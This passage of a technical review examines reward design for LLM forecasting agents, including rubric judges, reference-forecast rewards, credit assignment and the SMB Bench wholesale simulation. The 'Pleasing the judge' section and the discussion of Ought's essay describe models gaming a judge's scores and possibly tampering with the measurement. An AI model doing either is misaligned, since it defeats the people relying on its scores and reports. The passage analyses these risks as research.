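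The actual rubric scores how good a segment looks, on a scale from 0 to 1, rather than how much it improved the expected forecast. Subtracting a baseline removes the difference in average level, but the update still points the right way only if segments with higher scores also improve the forecast more. For example, one segment might find a notice of postponement but write it up carelessly and score 0.5, while another reviews familiar facts with great care and scores 0.8. If only the first improves the forecast, training will still favour the second, whatever happens to the vaccine.

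According to the paper, an imperfect rubric still estimates a segment's update more accurately than the outcome does, provided the rubric's error is smaller than the gap between the two standard deviations. This condition is easy to meet when luck is large, but it applies only to a single segment. Over many questions luck averages out, while a consistent bias in the judge does not. In the example, luck leaves an error of about 0.18 / √680, or 0.007, on a lesson learned from all 680 training questions, and about 0.04 on one learned from only 20. A fairly good judge is therefore most useful for specific lessons, such as how to read a regulator's calendar.

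### Where the improvement came from

Chai and colleagues started from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters. Before reinforcement learning, they trained it to use the fold tool by imitating 4,730 example segments. GLM-5.2 had screened the examples for fabrications and mismatched facts, and the selection ignored whether the final forecast was right.

The paper's own test, Polymarket-Sim, has 126 heavily traded questions from 31 August to 5 September 2026. The other test in the table is ForecastBench, a public benchmark of open questions, 229 of which had resolved by mid-September. The scores are ordinary yes-or-no Brier scores.

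| Version | Polymarket-Sim | ForecastBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.221 | 0.198 |
| With rubric training by PPO, no folding | 0.238 | 0.197 |
| With rubric training by GRPO, no folding | 0.162 | 0.179 |
| With folding, untrained | 0.193 | |
| With folding and imitation | 0.162 | 0.192 |
| The same, then rubric training by GRPO | 0.160 | 0.176 |
| The same, then rubric training by PPO | 0.147 | 0.151 |
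| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 1.6 trillion parameters | 0.153 | 0.199 |
| Market price | 0.134 | |

On Polymarket-Sim, the best version improved on the original model by 0.074. The harness contributed 0.028, imitation 0.031 and rubric training 0.015, or about a fifth of the total. If the forecasts before and after rubric training again differ by about 15 percentage points, the gain from rubric training has a standard error of about 0.013, so it could easily be due to chance. The best version's lead over DeepSeek-V4-Pro is even smaller, at 0.006.

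On ForecastBench, by contrast, rubric training by PPO gained 0.041, while folding and imitation together gained only 0.006. The larger gain is about four standard errors by the same rough method. The true uncertainty is greater because all the questions resolved within about two weeks and some concern the same kinds of data, such as daily temperatures. This is still the best evidence that the rubric helped.

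The results without folding only partly support Chai and colleagues' argument that rubric training works because the folds let the judge score each segment. PPO failed when the judge gave one score for the whole rollout, but GRPO with one score per rollout gained 0.059 on Polymarket-Sim, far more than either algorithm gained with segments. The versions with folding had also learned from imitation first, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the segments.

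The agents could also look up market prices, which count as a sound basis for a probability under the rubric. One question was whether someone would say "Leprechaun" in a certain television episode. An agent trained with GRPO moved from 4% to 95% after learning that a central character was half leprechaun and finding a high price on Polymarket. Someone did say the word. In Afifi and colleagues' tests, seeing the price improved forecasts by about 0.04 or more. If rubric training made the agents consult prices more often, their scores could improve without any better judgement of other evidence, and the paper doesn't report how often they consulted prices.

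DeepForecaster lacks the most important comparison, which is with a version trained on outcomes using the same harness and questions. Without it, we can't tell whether rewarding research works better than rewarding forecasts. The experiment would now be easy to run because the training questions have resolved. We could also use their outcomes to check whether, among several rollouts of one question, those with higher rubric scores made better forecasts.

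### Pleasing the judge

A model trained on a judge's scores learns to do whatever raises them. It may, for example, mention a competing scenario in every segment because the rubric rewards this, without letting the scenario affect its forecast. On questions from another benchmark, the agents' text grew from about 41,000 tokens per rollout to 47,000 after rubric training with PPO and 52,000 with GRPO. The increase could come from more thorough reasoning or from more elaborate presentation.

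One result partly supports this worry. On ForecastBench, the GRPO version's average confidence rose from 69.8% at its first fold to 74.9% at its last, while its Brier score, where lower is better, went from 0.176 to 0.183. It had been doing research by the rubric's standards, but its forecasts had not improved. The PPO version's score improved from 0.200 to 0.160 between folds on the same questions, so this isn't a general failure of rubric training.

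Defenders of rubrics reply that outcomes are too slow and noisy to use instead, and that spotting a mistake is easier than making a good forecast. DeepForecaster offers some support for the second point. GLM-5.2 scored 0.174 on Polymarket-Sim with an ordinary harness, and the model it judged reached 0.147. Slow outcomes are a reason to look for another reward, but they don't show that a particular rubric is good. A developer can check a rubric against a few hundred outcomes, even where that is too few to train an agent.

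Designers of rubrics for other tasks can use a known answer. *ARBOR* (2026) has a model compare successful and failed searches and write criteria from the differences. *LongTraceRL* (2026) rewards mentions of the right intermediate facts, but only when the answer is correct, because a model could otherwise earn reward by listing every name it had read. In forecasting, the first method would turn lucky forecasters' habits into criteria, and the second would withhold reward from sound research when the outcome was surprising. The method in *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) transfers better. It shows a judge good and deliberately flawed attempts at the same problem, so that the judge learns not to reward attempts for passing by luck or for fluent writing. Planting errors in forecasting rollouts would test a judge in the same way, without needing outcomes.

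### The argument for supervising the process

The case for rewarding research is older than these systems. In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of the research organisation Ought contrast systems optimised for final results with systems built from steps that people can understand and check one by one. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work before it launched because they trusted the plan and the parts. Stuhlmüller and Byun wanted people to be able to trust AI in the same way on tasks whose results nobody can wait for, and their first example was forecasting over years or decades.

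Their other argument, about safety, is that a sufficiently capable system trained on outcomes will find ways to make the measurement look good, perhaps by tampering with whatever does the measuring. This worry has less force for forecasts of public events that the agent can't influence. It applies rather well to DeepForecaster's judge, because the judge's mark is also a measurement that training pushes upwards. Stuhlmüller and Byun had in mind steps small enough for people, or something like people, to demonstrate and assess, which is quite different from having a model mark another model's 10,000-token segment.

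They also concede that training end to end almost always performs best on any single measure, as it did in computer vision and language processing. A commenter on Ought's post drew the opposite conclusion, that scarce human supervision might do more good if it were used to specify the outcome better. Forecasting favours the commenter's view because a proper scoring rule already specifies the outcome well, but forecasting has too few outcomes.

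### Echo: choosing a rubric by its results

UniPat AI, a start-up, uses outcomes to choose the rubric instead of training the model on them directly. UniPat AI (2026) announced its forecasting model, EchoZ-1.0, in an April press release. Like DeepForecaster, the model learns from open questions and is rewarded for its reasoning. A program proposes candidate criteria and keeps those whose marks agree best with forecasters' Elo ratings, which are based on head-to-head results after events resolve. Machine Heart's *Echo*, a trade-press article, adds that the search runs separately for each subject and maximises the rank correlation between the marks and the Elo ratings. The politics rubric has 20 dimensions, including whether the model noticed that something expected had not happened and whether it distinguished politicians' statements from their actions.

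This addresses the main weakness of a hand-written rubric, but it can fail in two ways. First, if the search used only the 12 models on UniPat AI's leaderboard, the best of 1,000 worthless rubrics would match the ranking with a correlation of around 0.8 by chance. Second, a rubric that ranks different models correctly may not correctly rank several attempts by the same model, which is what training needs. For example, stronger models may write in a recognisable style, and a rubric that rewarded that style would teach EchoZ to imitate it.

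UniPat AI reports that EchoZ came first on the leaderboard with 1034.2 points, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 1032.2. On the usual chess rating scale, a two-point lead means winning 50.3% of comparisons. The company runs the leaderboard itself, though it publishes the questions, forecasts and results. It does not compare the rubric with training on outcomes in the announcement.

### Dividing an outcome among the steps

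A developer can also keep the outcome as the reward and estimate how much each step contributed, instead of asking a judge. Zhang proves that records of what an agent read, what it did and the reward it received may not show whether a step helped or hurt. Suppose an agent opens the court filing in complicated cases and skips it in simple ones, the records don't show which cases were complicated, and every rollout receives the same reward. Opening the filing may have raised the reward in the complicated cases, or it may have lowered it. To find out, the developer has to return to the same point in a rollout and try the other action.

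Several methods avoid that expense, and they differ in how well they cope with luck. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, use a frozen copy of the original model as a gauge. After each tool call, they measure how probable the known correct answer has become, given everything the agent has read so far. If ℓ is the average log probability of the answer's tokens, the credit for a step is

log[(−ℓ before + ε) / (−ℓ after + ε)]

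where ε is a small constant. A step that halves the distance to certainty earns log 2, or 0.69, and a redundant search earns nothing. The method also shares credit with the preceding steps, since a search may only list the link that a later step opens, and it adds the ordinary outcome advantage. On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of difficult searches in a fixed collection, a 4-billion-parameter model improved from 7.2 to 35.6.

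In forecasting, the formula fails because the "correct answer" is an event that might have gone the other way. Suppose the true chance of a yes is 70%, and the frozen model starts at 50%. The table compares sound evidence, which moves the model to 70%, with misleading evidence, which moves it to 95%. The table omits ε for simplicity.

| Credit for the search | If yes | If no | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
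| TRACE, to 70% | +0.66 | −0.55 | +0.30 |
| TRACE, to 95% | +2.60 | −1.46 | **+1.38** |
| Change in log score, to 70% | +0.34 | −0.51 | **+0.08** |
| Change in log score, to 95% | +0.64 | −2.30 | −0.24 |

TRACE's extra logarithm gives a large reward for the last bit of certainty. That suits questions with a fixed answer, but in forecasting it rewards searches that make the model overconfident. The plain change in log score is proper and ranks the two searches correctly. If TRACE used it instead, the method would work on average even when outcomes depend on chance, but each credit would still be affected by the luck of one event and couldn't be computed until that event was decided.

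*RELACE* (Chakrabarti and Indurthi, 2026) uses hindsight differently, to divide the reward among a model's actions. When a task is over, it shows the model the final result and measures how much this raises the probability the model assigns to each earlier action. Actions whose probability rises most get more weight. The paper describes these weights as a measure of relevance, not of cause. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way completed 96% of tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, 5.5 percentage points more than with an earlier method.

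When the outcome depends on chance, this builds hindsight bias into the training. A search for signs of a strike looks more relevant after a strike happens, and less relevant if it never does. The overconfident 90% forecast from the Polymarket section gained 0.065 when the event happened and lost 0.235 when it didn't. If the search behind it gets a weight of 1.5 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, its average advantage changes from −0.025 to +0.033. More data wouldn't correct this bias, because the weights depend on the same luck as the rewards.

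In principle, a *critic*, the second network in PPO, works best. It learns from many rollouts to predict the final reward from any point, so its predictions average over luck, and the change in its prediction across a step is exactly what the ideal rubric measures. But an accurate critic is hard to train. *From Outcomes to Steps* (Liu, Kai and colleagues, 2026) tested critics by returning to the same point in a task, trying different actions, and completing the task several times after each one. Far from the end of the task, the critics ranked the actions little better than chance.

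Liu and colleagues therefore train the critic to predict the probability of success as well, and credit each step with the change in that probability. They weight this credit by the product of two measures of the predictions' reliability, both of which compare the critic's errors with those of a constant guess. Success rates rose by up to 4.1 percentage points. In forecasting, however, these measures would count the randomness of outcomes as critic error. Suppose half of an agent's forecasts have a 55% chance of being on the right side and half an 85% chance. A critic that predicted these chances exactly would have a Brier score of 0.1875, against 0.21 for always guessing 70%. Each measure would be about 0.11, so the credit would get only about 1% of its full weight. A forecasting version would have to compare the critic's score with the best achievable score instead of a perfect one.

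### Limits on learning from a reward at the end

Chen, Jia and colleagues, in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, work out how many attempts a learner needs when it sees only a final reward. For their algorithm, the number grows at most in proportion to

C × H³ / ε²

apart from logarithmic factors. H is the number of steps, ε is how far from the best policy the learner may end up, and C describes how many different situations the possible policies can lead to. Going from 10 steps to 40 multiplies the bound by 64, and halving the permitted shortfall multiplies it by four.

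They also prove that for some problems, a learner that sees only the final reward needs exponentially more attempts than one that sees a reward at every step. Similarly, a combination lock with ten dials takes at most a hundred tries to open if each dial clicks at the right digit, but may take ten billion if the only feedback is whether the lock opens.

A language model that can already search gets most steps nearly right from the start, so forecasting agents probably don't face the worst case. The proof also assumes that the reward at each step is a true part of the final goal, whereas a rubric's scores are more like guesses about which steps were right.

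## Mantic's forecasting agent: outcomes combined with a reference forecast

Outcomes are right on average but noisy. Using a judge's scores instead reduces the noise, but the judge may make the same mistake on every question. A developer can also combine the outcome with a steadier reference forecast in a single reward, as the forecasting start-up Mantic did for a search agent it presented in November 2026. Eight months earlier, Mantic had trained a simpler system on outcomes alone.

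### Training the forecaster on stored research

Scott Jeen, Matthew Aitchison and their colleagues at Mantic described the simpler system in March 2026, in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*. Research agents gather and summarise evidence on a question, and a separate model forecasts from the summary. If the question is whether the United States will attack Venezuela before 2026, the agents look for reports of a military build-up in the Caribbean, President Trump's statements and news about Venezuela's economy.

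The forecasting model describes several scenarios for when the event might next happen and gives each a weight. A program, rather than the model, then calculates the probability that the event happens before the deadline. For a question about whether two countries will sign a ceasefire within 90 days, the model might give a 30% weight to serious talks, with an 80% chance of signing in time, and a 70% weight to talks held for show, with a 10% chance. The forecast is then 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31.

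Mantic trained only the forecasting model, GPT-OSS-120B, on about 10,000 questions about whether an event would happen by a given date. The questions ran from August 2024 to December 2025, after the model's knowledge cutoff. The research phase ran once for each question before training began, so all eight rollouts of a question read the same summary. Mantic used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, in batches of 64. Larger batches tended to make training less stable, which is surprising because they average out more of the effects of luck.

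The reward was the Brier score. Mantic found training with the log score less stable, and suggests this is because the log score is unbounded.

For testing, Mantic used unseen questions from a Metaculus tournament for AI forecasters held in the second quarter of 2025. Metaculus's *baseline score* rescales the log score so that always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100:

baseline score = 100 × (1 + log₂ of the probability given to what happened)

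The last column of the table converts each average score back into a probability, the geometric mean of the probabilities given to what happened.

| Forecaster | Baseline score | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0 | 50% |
| Always 18.8%, the previous tournament's rate of yes answers | 22.3 | 58% |
| GPT-OSS-120B with research, before training | 38.6 | 65% |
| The same, after training | 45.8 | 69% |

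Training increased the model's lead over the constant 18.8% forecast from 16.3 points to 23.5, a gain of 44%. The trained model scored slightly higher than Gemini 3 Pro, the best general model in the comparison, but a gap that small means little. If one model forecasts 70%, another forecasts 80%, and the true chance is 75%, the difference between their scores on a single question has a standard deviation of about 34 points, so the average difference over 100 such questions would still have a standard error of more than three points.

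A version of GPT-OSS-120B without the research summaries or the scenario tool gained only three points from training, and never reached the 38.6 that the version with both scored before training. Together, the summaries and the tool added more than three points before any training and more than doubled the gain from training. One likely reason for the smaller gain without them is that a model with no news can learn general habits, such as caution, but not how to weigh evidence. Because Mantic removed the summaries and the tool together, the experiment can't show which mattered more.

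### Two places out of five

Averaging forecasts from different models usually improves them, but only to the extent that the models make different mistakes. If two forecasters each have a typical error of ten percentage points, their average has a typical error of 9.7 points when their errors have a correlation of 0.9, and 8.7 points when the correlation is 0.5.

Mantic searched for the best combination of five forecasts from any of the models. The winning ensemble contained two forecasts from the trained GPT-OSS-120B and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. When Mantic removed one model at a time and chose the best ensemble from the rest, removing Grok 4 worsened the score most, followed by removing the trained model. The other models were almost interchangeable because their forecasts were similar. In a three-model ensemble with Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, the trained model received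 56% of the weight.

This is better evidence that training helped than the narrow lead over Gemini 3 Pro, because it suggests that the trained model contributed something the stronger general models lacked. The exact weights are less reliable, since Mantic appears to have chosen them on the same questions it used to measure the result. Some of the difference between the models may also have existed before training, because an untrained GPT-OSS-120B could disagree with Gemini 3 Pro just as often but be wrong more often when it did.

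### One agent that researches and forecasts

Thinking Machines' *Training a Scalable Forecasting Agent (Guest Post with Mantic)* (2026) describes the later system, in which the same model does the research and makes the forecast, and the reward trains both. The model can search, run code and submit a probability distribution. It is built on Inkling 2 Small, which has 594 billion parameters and uses 17 billion at a time, according to Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026).

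Mantic wanted numerical questions and first looked for them on Metaculus and the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi, where about 848,000 had resolved in 2026. Removing duplicates left 304,000, and removing questions on sports, weather and cryptocurrency prices left 6,600. Removing questions on topics such as video views and next-day prices left 3,900. Mantic therefore had language models write 45,000 questions from news reports, much as in Future-as-Label. During training, scores also rose on held-out questions from the public platforms, so the agent was not just learning patterns specific to Mantic's generated questions.

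One of Mantic's example questions is how many vessels Japan's Foreign Ministry would report as remaining in the Persian Gulf by 30 June 2026. That date is eleven weeks before Inkling 2 Small's knowledge cutoff of 15 September, so the model may have learned the answer from its original training text. The test avoids this problem because all its forecasts are dated after the cutoff.

### Nine years of waiting for data

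A search agent in training needs information as it stood on the date of each question, and thousands of rollouts need this at once. Outside data services limit how many requests a customer can make. Mantic estimates that this training run would have taken about nine years within those limits.

Mantic continuously collects news, economic data and other sources in its own databases, which return only what was available before the forecast date. One of these sources is a copy of Wikipedia's full revision history, containing 1.32 terabytes of text. The agent can search this copy by meaning, as Wikipedia stood on any past date, and read many old pages with a single query. Wikipedia's public interface can search only the current encyclopedia and returns old versions one page at a time.

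Continuous collection also guards against the leaks that El Lahib and colleagues found in date-filtered search results. If a program saves a page on the day it appears, later edits can't change the saved copy. The protection is weaker for pages published before collection began, because Mantic has to rely on someone else's dates for them.

Training was also asynchronous, with the agent still producing rollouts while the model's weights were being updated. This made experiments three times as fast but left the rollouts slightly stale. That lag is much easier to correct than the lag of 90 daily rounds in the FutureWorld example.

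### Matching a larger model for less

On 200 numerical questions, the trained agent was about as accurate as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at medium effort and cost a fifteenth as much per forecast. Mantic used the saving to make 100,000 forecasts. For each company in the S&P 500 and each of 50 economic and political scenarios, the agent forecast next year's revenue and earnings per share, once assuming the scenario happens and once assuming it doesn't.

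These forecasts demonstrate low cost but not accuracy. Because a scenario either happens or doesn't, at least half of these conditional forecasts can never be compared with a result. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) puts such questions first among the field's remaining challenges. Training on outcomes doesn't directly help with forecasts for scenarios that never happen, though an agent may carry over what it learned from ordinary questions.

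### Adding a reference forecast to the reward

Luck affects numerical questions as much as yes-or-no questions. In a simulation by Mantic, an overconfident forecast had a better log score than a calibrated one in 60% of 250 draws, but its average score was 1.16 worse.

To reduce this noise, Mantic has an ensemble of leading models forecast each training question through the same harness (the program that supplies a model's tools and prompts). The agent's reward then mixes the log score on the real outcome with the log score it could expect if the ensemble's forecast were true. With a weight λ on the outcome, a mixture of this kind is

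r = λ × log p(y) + (1 − λ) × Σₖ ref(k) × log p(k)

Here p(k) is the probability the agent gives to outcome k, ref(k) is the probability the reference forecast gives to it, and y is the outcome that occurred. Only the first term is affected by chance, because it depends on y.

If outcome k has a true chance of P(k), the average reward is

Σₖ [λ × P(k) + (1 − λ) × ref(k)] × log p(k)

The quantities in square brackets add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution. The expression is the expected log score if outcomes followed that distribution. Since the log score is proper, the agent does best by reporting this distribution, which is a mixture of the true distribution and the reference.

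Take a yes-or-no question with a true chance of 0.7, a reference of 0.6 and equal weights. The mixture is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.65, and an agent that forecasts q earns on average

0.65 × log q + 0.35 × log(1 − q)

The slope of this expression is 0.65/q − 0.35/(1 − q), which is zero at q = 0.65. The same argument works for the Brier score and any other proper scoring rule, because an expected score is an average weighted by the probabilities of the outcomes.

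| Reward for a forecast of | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only, event happens | −0.511 | −0.431 | −0.357 | −0.223 | **−0.105** |
| Mixed, event happens | −0.592 | −0.555 | −0.526 | **−0.500** | −0.545 |
| Mixed, event does not happen | **−0.795** | −0.864 | −0.950 | −1.194 | −1.643 |
| Mixed, on average | −0.653 | **−0.647** | −0.653 | −0.708 | −0.874 |

If the agent learns from the outcome alone, training moves every forecast of an event that happens towards 1. Adding the reference forecast limits this. When the event happens, the mixed reward is highest for a forecast of 0.8, so even then a forecast of 0.9 is too high. When the event doesn't happen, the reward is highest for a forecast of 0.3.

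### How much weight to give the outcome

Halving the outcome's weight halves the standard deviation that luck adds to the reward. With log scores and a true chance of 70%, the two-standard-error test used earlier needs about 310 outcomes to show that a forecast of 70% is better than one of 80%. It needs only about 80 if a correct reference forecast has the other half of the weight.

The cost is that the agent also learns part of the reference's error. Suppose the reference is wrong by b on a certain kind of question, always in the same direction, and the agent learns from n independent questions of that kind. If it simply averages the mixed targets, its expected squared error is

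λ² × p(1 − p) / n + (1 − λ)² × b²

The first term is luck and the second is the inherited error. The sum is smallest when

λ = b² / [b² + p(1 − p) / n]

If the true chance is 0.7 and the reference forecast is 0.6, weighting the outcome and the reference equally is best with about 21 such questions. The typical error is then 7 percentage points, compared with 10 for either source alone. With 210 questions, the outcome should have 91% of the weight. A fixed weight is therefore a compromise in a set of 45,000 questions, which can include thousands about company earnings and only a handful about coups.

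If the ensemble is sometimes too high and sometimes too low on similar questions, those errors average out too, and the reference should get more weight than the formula gives it. The harmful errors are the ones all the leading models share. If they all underestimate how often governments miss their own deadlines, averaging their forecasts does not correct the error.

The method of averaging also matters. Hege and Kutyniok (2026), in *Proxy Scoring Enables Benchmarking LLM Forecasters Without Waiting for Outcomes*, scored models against the combined forecasts of other models. Those scores agreed closely with Brier scores computed from outcomes and varied much less over time, but simple means and medians could work poorly. Averaging the log odds and then moving the result further from 50% worked better. For forecasts of 60%, 70% and 80%, the average log odds correspond to about 71%, and multiplying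 them by 1.5 gives 79%. This adjustment can be justified when each forecaster has some evidence that the others lack. Hege and Kutyniok tested it for ranking models, but a correct ranking is not enough for a reward. If the adjustment is too large, an agent trained with it learns to be overconfident.

A reference forecast could also help when outcomes arrive late, because its part of the reward is available on the day of the forecast. A live system could apply that part immediately and add the outcome's part months later. Mantic trained on past events, so it did not need to wait for outcomes.

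### Can the agent surpass its reference?

An agent rewarded only for agreeing with the reference can at best reproduce it, apart from lucky deviations. If the reward also gives any weight to the outcome, the agent can do better than the reference. In the example, the reference is wrong by ten percentage points and the agent's target by five. The target's expected log score is 0.006 below the best possible, and the reference's is 0.022 below. With enough related questions, an agent that learns the target exactly therefore forecasts better than the ensemble used in its training. Mantic could then add the improved agent to the ensemble and repeat the process.

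In practice the agent may fall short of its target, because it is one model making one attempt, while the ensemble combines several models that each do their own research. If those models found a court filing that the agent missed, the agent can't make up for that by adjusting its final probability. The reference may also help with this. A rollout that finds the filing will probably end closer to the ensemble's forecast and receive a higher reward, and luck affects that reward less than it would an outcome reward.

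The agent matched Claude Fable 5.2, but this doesn't show whether outcomes helped it beyond what it could have learned by copying. Ye and colleagues trained a small model to imitate a larger one, and its accuracy on Forecast-Dojo rose from 34.8% to 42.8% without any outcome reward. Separating the two effects would require training the same agent with λ at 0, at 1 and in between, and comparing each version with the ensemble.

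### Tournament winners with untrained models

In the summer of 2026, two AI systems, one of them Mantic's, beat all of the more than 600 human forecasters in the Metaculus Cup, the first time any AI had done so. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reproduces the table of 20 August, when a bot called laertes led with 661 points and Mantic was fifth with 533, behind two people. A finishing place in one cup therefore depends heavily on a few late questions. De Neufville, who works with Mantic's competitor Preseen, also reports that AI agents have probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, meaning that their scores no longer differ clearly.

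FutureEval, a series of contests run by Metaculus, gives a longer record. It compares a team of bots with a team of professional forecasters on the same questions, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The figures are from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

| Season | Bot team's score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
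| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap has a p-value of 0.935, which implies a standard error of about three points. The true gap could be anywhere from six points in the bots' favor to six against them, but a gap as large as the one in early 2025 is very unlikely. Individual professionals still took the top four places. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so the near-tie applies only to the best ten bots.

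Little of this progress seems to come from training on outcomes. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes the typical AI superforecaster as a general model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, in a program that guides it through a long research process. Mantic beat the Metaculus community's combined forecast in autumn 2025 without fine-tuning. Its November agent can't have won the summer cup, because Inkling 2 Small wasn't released until 5 November. The trained GPT-OSS-120B could have contributed to that win.

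Newer general models explain part of the improvement. Metaculus enters many bots that use the same prompt and differ only in their model. According to *FutureEval Spring Results*, the best of these used GPT-5.1 and finished 18th in the spring tournament. The ten highest-placed outside bot-makers who answered a survey all used GPT-5.2 or later in their final ensembles. The bots that placed above the best Metaculus bot therefore had newer models as well as different harnesses.

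*AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, estimates that a good harness helps about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. It also reports that 86% of the winning bots in the autumn of 2025 combined several forecasts. Alexander estimates that specialised forecasters are about six months ahead of general models. By either estimate, a developer who stopped improving a harness would lose the advantage within a year.

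Harnesses can also correct some of the same faults as training. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) combined searching agents with a supervisor that reconciles their forecasts and a statistical correction for the models' habitual biases. Xu and colleagues want this kind of separate calibrator compared with reinforcement learning. Because a good harness may already fix some of these faults, the gain from training a raw model probably overstates what training would add to one. Mantic's March experiment is a better guide because the research and the scenario tool were already in place. Training still added seven points, though the model began well below the best.

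Measuring smaller gains requires a larger test than most tournaments provide. Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, built one from 1,417 past questions and a fixed collection of 15 million documents. It can detect differences of 0.004 in Brier score and show whether an agent is stronger in research or in judgement. Their own forecaster beat the best single agent by 0.011. A test of this size could compare a trained model with an untrained one in the same harness.

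A small tournament experiment from autumn 2025 shows how hard the comparison is without such controls. A bot-maker spent $1,670 training o4-mini on 344 questions with OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning service, using a reward that was 60% forecast accuracy and 40% quality of reasoning. Another bot in the tournament used ordinary o4-mini and a simpler harness. On the 35 questions that both entered, the trained bot averaged 3.2 baseline points and the untrained one averaged 4.2. The trained bot did better on the nine numerical questions and worse on the 26 yes-or-no questions, but with so few questions, luck could explain either result. The trained bot also used three teams of agents, while the other took the median of five forecasts, so even a clear difference in scores would not have shown whether the training or the harness was responsible.

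## When the agent's own actions shape the delayed outcome: SMB Bench

When a forecasting agent says 70% instead of 40%, it usually changes only its score, but a buyer's decisions change what happens next. If a buyer orders too few tomatoes on Monday, the shelves are empty on Wednesday, a restaurant gets half its delivery on Thursday, and a month later the restaurant is ordering less. Nobody can look up what the restaurant would have ordered after a full delivery. Credit assignment then requires tracing a decision's effects on later events as well as the agent's reasoning.

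*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) studies this problem with SMB Bench, a simulated wholesale business. The agent searches the business's records, not the web, and the simulation leaves out most complications of real events. That makes it easier to see whether an agent recognises the delayed effects of its own decisions.

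### Ninety mornings at a produce wholesaler

Each run lasts 90 days. The agent buys 18 to 20 kinds of fresh produce for walk-in shoppers and for six restaurants and caterers. Every morning it starts a new conversation and can learn what happened before only from its notebook and the business records. It can query the records, compare suppliers' quotes and place orders. It can also switch on *cover* for a customer, so the business fills any gap in that customer's delivery by buying locally at about two and a half times the wholesale price. A program then runs the rest of the day. The only score is the change in the value of the business, measured after the last day.

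The agent's decisions also change its evidence about demand, because sales records leave out what customers would have bought if the product had been in stock. If the business sold 9 kg of a product on a day when that product was out of stock for 8 of the 16 opening hours, demand was probably closer to 18 kg. An agent that treats 9 kg as the demand will order too little again.

SMB Bench has six businesses, each in three versions. In the normal version, short deliveries don't reduce later orders. In the customer-loss version, three weeks of 10% shortfalls cut a customer's order volume by two-thirds. The supplier-shock version adds a cheap supplier that becomes unreliable from day 21. All three versions look identical on the first morning.

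Bansal and colleagues tested 16 models in 859 runs. Only three models did better on average than a fixed buying rule that orders enough to cover recent demand plus a small buffer.

| Buyer | Average profit per quarter |
|---|---|
| Program with perfect foresight | $16,923 |
| Program following expert practice | $10,795 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $7,749 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $7,703 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $7,275 |
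| Fixed buying rule | $6,412 |
| GPT-6 Luna, the lowest-scoring model | −$8,667 |

### Noticing a problem without fixing it

For nine of the models, Bansal and colleagues also compared what the agents wrote with what they did. These models had 323 quarters in which short deliveries could drive customers away. In 21.4% of these quarters, the agent wrote that falling orders were linked to its own shortfalls. It both made this link and extended cover to all six customers within three mornings in only 3.7% of the 323 quarters.

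These percentages understate the agents' performance, because some agents had avoided the problem. Gemini 4 Argon had full cover by day 14 in all its customer-loss quarters, so it had little left to diagnose. But even in the 69 quarters with a written diagnosis, the agent responded promptly in only 12. Grok 4.7 diagnosed the problem in 26 quarters but didn't act promptly in any of them.

The same gap appeared in ordinary restocking. In 107 of 136 cases where an agent wrote down a demand forecast, it stocked less than 60% of that amount. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol raised their orders in only 8 of the 50 cases where they had written that they should. When Bansal and colleagues replayed those episodes with the missing orders added, results improved by 1.3% to 2.7% of sales, so the agents had been right to note that they should order more.

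In one run, Gemini 4 Argon found the cause through something close to an experiment. It covered two customers on day 2 and left the other four exposed. By day 10, the exposed customers' orders had roughly halved while the covered customers' orders had held steady, and the agent covered the remaining four that morning.

### Training from a saved morning

Bansal and colleagues then trained Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. They took archived runs by leading models, picked a morning between day 60 and day 85, and restored the business exactly as it stood. The model then played the rest of the quarter four times. A continuation earned 1 if it finished with more profit than the archived run and 0 if it didn't, or if it broke down. The advantage was

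(reward − group mean) / group mean

so a single winner among four gets +3 and the others −1. The table shows four continuations from day 60 of a supplier-shock quarter. The archived run had lost $3,632.

| Continuation | Ordered in the first three days | Undelivered to customers | Profit for the quarter | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,364 kg | 19 kg | −$2,725 | +1 |
| B | 956 kg | 30 kg | −$2,883 | +1 |
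| C, which switched cover off | 667 kg | 110 kg | −$3,725 | −1 |
| D, which ran out of cash | 642 kg | 60 kg | −$3,737 | −1 |

This reward ignores the size of a win or loss, and C missed the target by only about $100. Bansal and colleagues also tried using the profit itself as the reward, but a run that broke down counted as a loss of $65,000, which distorted the comparison. If three continuations lose $20,000 each and the fourth breaks down, each of the three beats the average of the others by $15,000, so training encourages three poor performances. On the same starting mornings, the share of continuations that finished fell to 69% with dollar rewards, compared with 94% with the simpler reward.

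Copying good buyers worked even worse. A related model trained on 65,235 actions from profitable runs broke down in 17 of 24 tests and never beat the archived result. This may be because the archives contained the buyers' actions but not their private reasoning.

### What a replay can compare

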